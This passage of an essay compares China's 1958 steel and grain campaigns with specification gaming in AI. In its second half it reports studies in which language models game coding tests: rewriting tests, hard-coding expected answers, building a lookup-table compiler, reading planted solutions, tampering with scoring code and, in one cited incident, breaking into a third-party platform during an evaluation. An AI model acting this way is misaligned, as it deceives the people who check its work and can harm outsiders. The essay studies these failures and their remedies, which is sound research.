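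The last tons produced that autumn very probably meet the looser definition. The steel drive as a whole does not meet the stricter one. Output of usable steel rose in 1958, so China's industrial strength was nowhere near a minimum.

### What Goodhart's law leaves unexplained

The popular story treats four separate failures as one. The target left out quality and cost, officials sent false reports, untrained people made bad iron despite doing their best, and Mao misjudged what the country could do.

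One objection is that only the omission and the lying have anything to do with Goodhart's law. A farmer who has never smelted will make bad iron whether or not anybody counts the tons, and Mao's belief cannot be an effect of the target because it was the reason for the target. His own account supports this. At Lushan he recalled reading many reports on the small furnaces, and "everyone said it could be done" and that with enough hard work they could raise the quality, reduce the cost and lower the sulphur content. So the leaders had thought about quality, at least somewhat, but had been wrong about what hard work could achieve. Peking Review conceded in December, in a passage that Wagner quotes, that the early emphasis had been on technique and "the quantity of output", but adding a quality requirement to the target would not have taught anyone to run a blast furnace.

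One reply is that farmers' ignorance of smelting did little damage until the target set them to making steel on a huge scale. By Mao's count, ninety million people "went into battle". His mistaken belief would also have done less damage if officials had felt safe sending him honest reports.

The reply is convincing about the lack of skill, which is another example of the extremal failure, since a higher target forced officials to use less competent people. It is less convincing about Mao. Fear and ambition help to explain why his error spread and lasted, but he and his ministers had to make the error first. If they had had a sound idea of what China could produce, they might have kept the March target, which the country met even when only usable steel is counted. Goodhart's law explains why people met an impossible target in destructive ways, but not why their leaders chose it.

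### Evidence from grain quotas

Economists and political scientists have measured what targets and careers did to officials during the Leap, but their data concern grain.

From 1958 the central government gave most counties a grain yield target that depended on their location. Liu and Zhou (2022), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, compared counties near the boundaries where the target changed. Close neighbours usually have similar soil and weather, so if deaths jump at the boundary and nothing else important changes there, the target is a likely cause. They estimate that a target one standard deviation higher, roughly a typical difference between counties, raised the 1960 death rate by 18 per thousand, and they find that higher targets led to excessive procurement. This is a very large effect, given that the average county death rate that year was 28 per thousand, according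 to He and Wu (2025), in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*.

Fan and colleagues document the false reporting. On 8 June 1958, a commune in Henan claimed a record wheat yield of about 15 tons a hectare. By 22 September the record claim had reached 64 tons, and Guangdong had claimed 450 tons a hectare for rice. All 22 provinces in their table overstated their 1958 grain output, by amounts ranging from 13 percent in Jilin to 308 percent in Shandong.

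Fan and colleagues compared two flows of grain between 1954 and 1966 to find out who knew about the famine. The central government decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much procured grain to sell back to hungry villages. By 1959 the provinces were already selling more back where the famine was worse, but the centre did not favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine and the centre did not. However, the data only show what each level did, and a central government that knew and did not care could have acted the same way. They argue against this reading because the centre also cut the area sown with grain in 1959, which would make little sense if its leaders knew food was short. They also acknowledge that a few reports of shortage reached the centre that year, and that it told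 local officials to solve the problem themselves.

Ambition seems to have made matters worse. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compares provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members. Alternates had more to gain by impressing Mao, because promotion to full membership brought much greater privileges and power, while full members had little chance of rising further. Excess procurement was about 3 percent higher in provinces led by alternates, which corresponds to about 1.1 more deaths per thousand.

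A study by He and Wu looked at fear instead, using the number of people purged in each of about 1,400 counties in 1957. Officials in counties with more victims were more likely to exaggerate their harvests. Moving from a lightly purged county (55 victims) to a heavily purged one (226) raised the chance that officials would leave villagers with less than a subsistence ration by 11 percentage points. The same difference was associated with a rise in the average famine-year death rate from 26 to 28 per thousand.

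The fear and ambition that led party secretaries to exaggerate grain harvests probably affected their steel reports too, since the same secretaries were handling both quotas in the same autumn, under the same superiors. The estimates for grain do not apply to steel, because an inflated harvest report led the state to take more food from the people who had grown it, and inflated iron figures had no equally direct effect. Iron output was also harder to fake, because a visitor could ask to see the iron. This may be why officials who were short of iron melted shovels instead of making up figures, as they did for grain.

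### Lushan, July 1959

By the summer of 1959 the party was correcting some of this. It had cut the 1959 steel target in December 1958, and Mao noted in May that a conference in Shanghai had cut it again. Around the end of June, he asked for a book about people who had stood by the truth during the Leap and "did not make false reports". But the correction was weak. The historians Teiwes and Sun ask why so powerful a leader had so little effect when he tried to moderate the Leap, and report his complaint that others treated his efforts as "rightist and retrogressive". Officials had learned in 1957 and 1958 that moderation was dangerous, and some evidently still thought so even when Mao recommended it.

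The leadership met that July at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi province. On 14 July the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a long letter criticising the Leap's radicalism and the false reporting of yields. According to Fan and colleagues, the letter did not mention famine.

Mao answered before the whole conference on 23 July. He said that the mass smelting of steel had been his idea, that with the target of 10.7 million tons "we rushed into a great catastrophe", and that "the main responsibility is mine". He described himself as a complete outsider in economic construction. He also quoted an ancient curse that the inventor of burial puppets should have no descendants, and asked whether it applied to him, since one of his sons had been killed and another had gone mad.

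In the same speech, Mao made it clear that criticizing the Leap was risky. He called it only a partial failure and warned wavering comrades that they were just "thirty kilometres away from the rightists". He argued that the state would collapse if the newspapers printed one mistake from each of the country's 700,000 production brigades. Mao later recalled that, during the meeting, the Central Committee received a report that praised the Leap and proposed a high target. The committee circulated the report, and officials telephoned it to the provinces to help the attack on "right opportunism".

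Mao had Peng dismissed as defence minister. Fan and colleagues argue that his fate frightened local officials into reporting high harvests and concealing deaths.

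## How well does the case illustrate specification gaming in AI?

AI systems also meet targets in ways that defeat their purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this specification gaming and define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many researchers call it reward hacking, after the numerical score, or reward, used in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program tries different actions, and the training process makes those followed by a high score more likely.

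OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example of specification gaming, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

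Krakovna and colleagues collected about 60 such cases. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the block over instead. In another, people judged through a camera whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera.

### Language models and their tests

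Programmers check software with tests, which run the code and compare the result with the right answer. Passing the tests is a proxy for working software, and a language model that writes code can game it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models do this. It takes coding problems from two established benchmarks and alters the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, the altered test might require it to reject 7. A program that follows the instructions must fail that test. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so they counted every pass as cheating.

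On ImpossibleBench's 349 tasks based on real bugs in open-source software, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76 percent of the time when the researchers changed one expected answer, and 54 percent when they added a test that contradicted an existing one. On short programming puzzles with one changed answer, it cheated only 2.9 percent of the time. Some models rewrote the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or that counted calls to give different answers to the same question. Ten months later, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, ran ImpossibleBench on four newer models, which cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks.

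Some apparent gaming may be misunderstanding. A programmer who finds that a test contradicts the written brief might reasonably suspect that the brief is out of date. Zhong and colleagues could not always tell whether a model was making excuses or had misread the task.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 tasks that an agent could in principle do honestly, from a small program for reading data files to the core of an operating system. The agent sees a written specification and a set of tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests check the same features in combination, as in real use. A program that met the specification would pass both sets, so the researchers measure gaming by the difference between the two pass rates. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones.

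The most extreme case involved a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that just looked them up. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the attempts chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

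Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, agents built parts that worked on their own but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because its parts did not share the information they needed. Zhao and colleagues also count this as gaming, but it is hard to distinguish from ordinary bad engineering.

In a simpler test, Roth and colleagues put the solutions to 89 computing tasks, along with the tests that would grade them, in a folder called "admin" and automatically recorded whether a model opened the files. When the task instructions contained no warning, five models from 2026 opened them in 23 to 48 percent of runs. This was not always underhand. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it.

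### Who compares AI with the furnaces

Hanchung Lee's *The AI Great Leap Forward* (2026), the best-developed use of the furnaces in writing about AI, compares the steel campaign with companies that order every department to adopt AI. In Lee's account, people who have never trained or evaluated a model build tools that look right but give wrong answers. Managers rank staff by how many prompts each person writes, and when one team reports that AI has cut development time by 40 percent, the next reports 60. Lee calls this Goodhart's law "at organizational scale".

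Lee's essay describes a failure of human management, and the analogy to the furnaces is fairly close. Employees with careers to protect game the measure, and the AI is only their equipment, like the furnace. But Lee mostly offers anecdotes about unnamed companies. The essay also repeats the simplified history that Wagner disputes, in which every village had to make steel and all of it was useless. Its account of inflated reports comes from the grain campaign rather than the steel campaign.

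Amundsen (2026), in *The AI Great Leap Forward (a warning)*, recommended Lee's essay as a sobering way to look at the present. Other writers have compared the Leap to AI more loosely. In Fortune (2023), Christian Auty looked for lessons about AI in Mao's errors, starting with Mao's boast about overtaking Britain in steel production. The Daily Economy's *China's AI Hype Echoes Mao's 'Satellite' Era* compares the Leap to China's state-directed AI industry and casts doubt on whether most of the country's 4,311 "leading" AI enterprises develop any AI.

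Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, seem to prefer Soviet factories to the backyard furnaces as examples. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses a nail factory that made huge, useless nails when its quota was set by weight. The LessWrong article *Goodhart's Law* describes a factory that made tiny shoes because its quota was set by the number of shoes. Manheim and Garrabrant used the cobra bounty. These stories fit a capable AI system better than the furnaces do, because the nail factory, unlike the furnace crews, presumably knew how to make a good product.

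### Officials and models side by side

| | Steel drive, 1958 | Language model on a coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the objective | Mao and the Political Bureau, with increases at lower levels | Developers and users who write the task and its tests |
| Who optimises | Local officials, and the villagers they mobilised | The training process, then the model, sometimes with a search program that picks the best score |
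| What the measure omits | Quality, fuel, tools, the harvest | Anything that no test checks |
| Whether the optimiser knows the result is bad | Some officials did; others expected quality to improve | Models often show signs of knowing; a training process knows nothing |
| False product or false report | Mostly bad iron, but false reports for grain | Mostly bad code, sometimes interference with the scoring |
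| Who can object | Almost nobody, safely | The model, if its instructions provide for it, and the developers |
| How fast errors show | Within months, after the tools and crops had gone | Within minutes if someone runs a good hidden test, otherwise in use |

There is fairly good evidence that AI models are aware when they cheat. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models which cheated on its tasks showed awareness that users did not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. In one run, Roth and colleagues forbade the model GLM-5.2 to read the contents of the admin folder. After running the files there, the model reasoned that perhaps only reading them was forbidden. Mao, by contrast, seems to have believed for months that hard work would produce good iron.

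Errors also stayed hidden longer in China because people were afraid to mention them. Marxists Internet Archive's *Great Leap Forward* dates cautious warnings from Chen Yun and other leaders to early 1959, when most of the backyard furnaces had already stopped. A developer can run a hidden test on the day a model writes its code, but only if someone has thought to write the test.

### A pot, an ingot and a report

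Zhong and colleagues quote a user who complained that a coding assistant "just casually deleted my test file" when the tests failed. Because a test measures the work, deleting it is more like throwing away the scales that weigh the steel than like melting down a pot.

GPT-5 came closer to the furnaces' destruction of useful goods when it worked on Django, a widely used package for building websites. An altered test required one error code to equal two different words. GPT-5 changed Django so that the error code would count as equal to any word. The test could then pass, but only because GPT-5 had ruined a useful comparison. Unlike a melted pot, though, the old code can be restored from a saved copy.

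The lookup-table compiler, which scored well but could not compile anything new, is an almost exact counterpart to the worthless ingot. The database that passed 35 percent of its hidden tests is more like high-sulphur iron, which a foundry could still cast. The samples of finished steel beside the furnace in Hefei had reportedly come from a modern factory. Similarly, in several of Roth and colleagues' runs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro copied the reference solution or planned to submit it as its own work.

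It is harder to find an AI equivalent of an inflated report, because in these studies a program calculates the score regardless of what the model says about its work. The nearest equivalent is interfering with the calculation. METR found models exploiting bugs in its scoring code, and Zhong and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 altered a timing function to trick the scoring program. Krakovna and colleagues call this reward tampering, and imagine an advanced system that takes over its own computer and sets its reward to a high value. Chinese local governments were in a similar position in 1958, since they controlled the bureaus that compiled their statistics.

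### How far the comparison holds

The most obvious objection to the comparison is that the villagers were coerced and did not know how to make steel, whereas a model may be able to do the job and take a shortcut anyway. The studies offer some evidence for both kinds of failure. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. In SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps between visible and hidden scores. These results are compatible because SpecBench's gap includes plain incompetence, like that of the villagers, while ImpossibleBench's tests, like the steel target, cannot be met honestly at any level of skill.

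Mao misjudged both what China could produce and how to measure it. Econbrowser's *Thinking about The Great Leap Forward* emphasises the use of political mobilisation to reach goals that technocrats considered unrealistic. OpenAI's researchers misjudged only what the points measured in the boat race, which was possible to finish. Specification gaming does not require an impossible target, so the furnaces are a poor example for isolating the effect of a bad measure.

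Studies of purges and promotions during the Leap help to explain why officials chased targets, but not why AI models do, because a training process involves no careers or fear. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by a research institute concerned with AI risk, describes a case at OpenAI in which selection by score was enough to produce odd behavior. A reward model, a program that scores another model's outputs during training, happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention creatures, OpenAI used some of their outputs to train further models, and several models ended up mentioning them persistently.

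The comparison is much stronger on how the measure diverged from the goal. In the compiler run, the genuine compiler had a visible score of 53 percent and a hidden score of 43 percent, while the lookup table scored 97 percent and zero. This is a strong Goodhart effect as El-Mhamdi and Hoang define it, and the last rows of the village example show the same effect.

The steel drive also used up things that nobody was counting, such as tools and farm labour. Most of these AI experiments ran on isolated computers and wasted little except computing time, but agents that are not isolated can do more damage. Roth and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face was a third party, and its security did not count towards the score.

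### Which remedies carry over

A steelworks that tested the iron before counting it would have rejected much of the 1958 output. The equivalent for coding is to hide some or all of the tests from the model. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks, which could be solved without cheating. Letting models read the tests but not change them preserved performance on those tasks. It also stopped models from rewriting tests, which was the main way Claude Opus 4.1 cheated, but not from writing code to fit a particular test.

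Inspection after the fact is less reliable. When Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read records of successful cheating, the models caught 86 to 89 percent of it on the short puzzles but only 42 to 65 percent on the larger software tasks. In one case the inspecting model accepted the cheating model's explanation that its change kept the software compatible with older versions.

Adding measures has had mixed results. The cost and productivity targets that China's planners dropped before the Leap might have exposed some of the waste. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features. The gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed on several others. They conclude that richer tests help an agent that can do the work but lacks feedback, and can backfire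 when the work is too difficult. A quality target in 1958 would probably have had the same limits.

Protected dissent has a direct counterpart in AI testing. Zhong and colleagues gave models the option of ending an attempt by flagging the task for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory software tests fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, with little loss of honest performance. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Stricter instructions also reduced cheating. On contradictory puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under loose instructions and 1 percent under instructions to stop and explain any flawed test, while o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time under the strict version. Models may be more likely to stop when the instructions treat stopping as an acceptable result, but these findings don't show that they need protection in the way officials did.

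General warnings work less well. Mao's warning not to sacrifice agriculture to steel did not keep farmers in the fields. Roth and colleagues gave models a vague warning that the task might contain a vulnerability they should avoid. Claude Opus 5 then opened the planted files in 17 percent of runs, down from 31 percent, but Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 60 percent, up from 48 percent. When the researchers named the forbidden folder, three of the five models never opened it, but Gemini still did in 16 percent of runs. A designer can rarely be so specific, because the loophole that matters is usually one that nobody has noticed. MIRI reports a test in which the rate of gaming was 95 percent with a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, and 80 percent without it.

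Small trials would probably have saved China a great deal of iron if the leaders had waited for honest results. AI benchmarks are also small trials, but results from one do not transfer well to another. The four models that cheated on most of ImpossibleBench cheated on at most 2 percent of the tasks in another benchmark, EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

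The gap between visible and hidden scores can also be much wider on large projects. In SpecBench, the worst gap was 21 percentage points on projects under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on those over 25,000. Project size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so large projects do not always go wrong. But a developer who tried an agent only on small projects could badly underestimate the risk. Officials made a similar mistake when they saw small furnaces working in Dabieshan and told the rest of the country to copy them.
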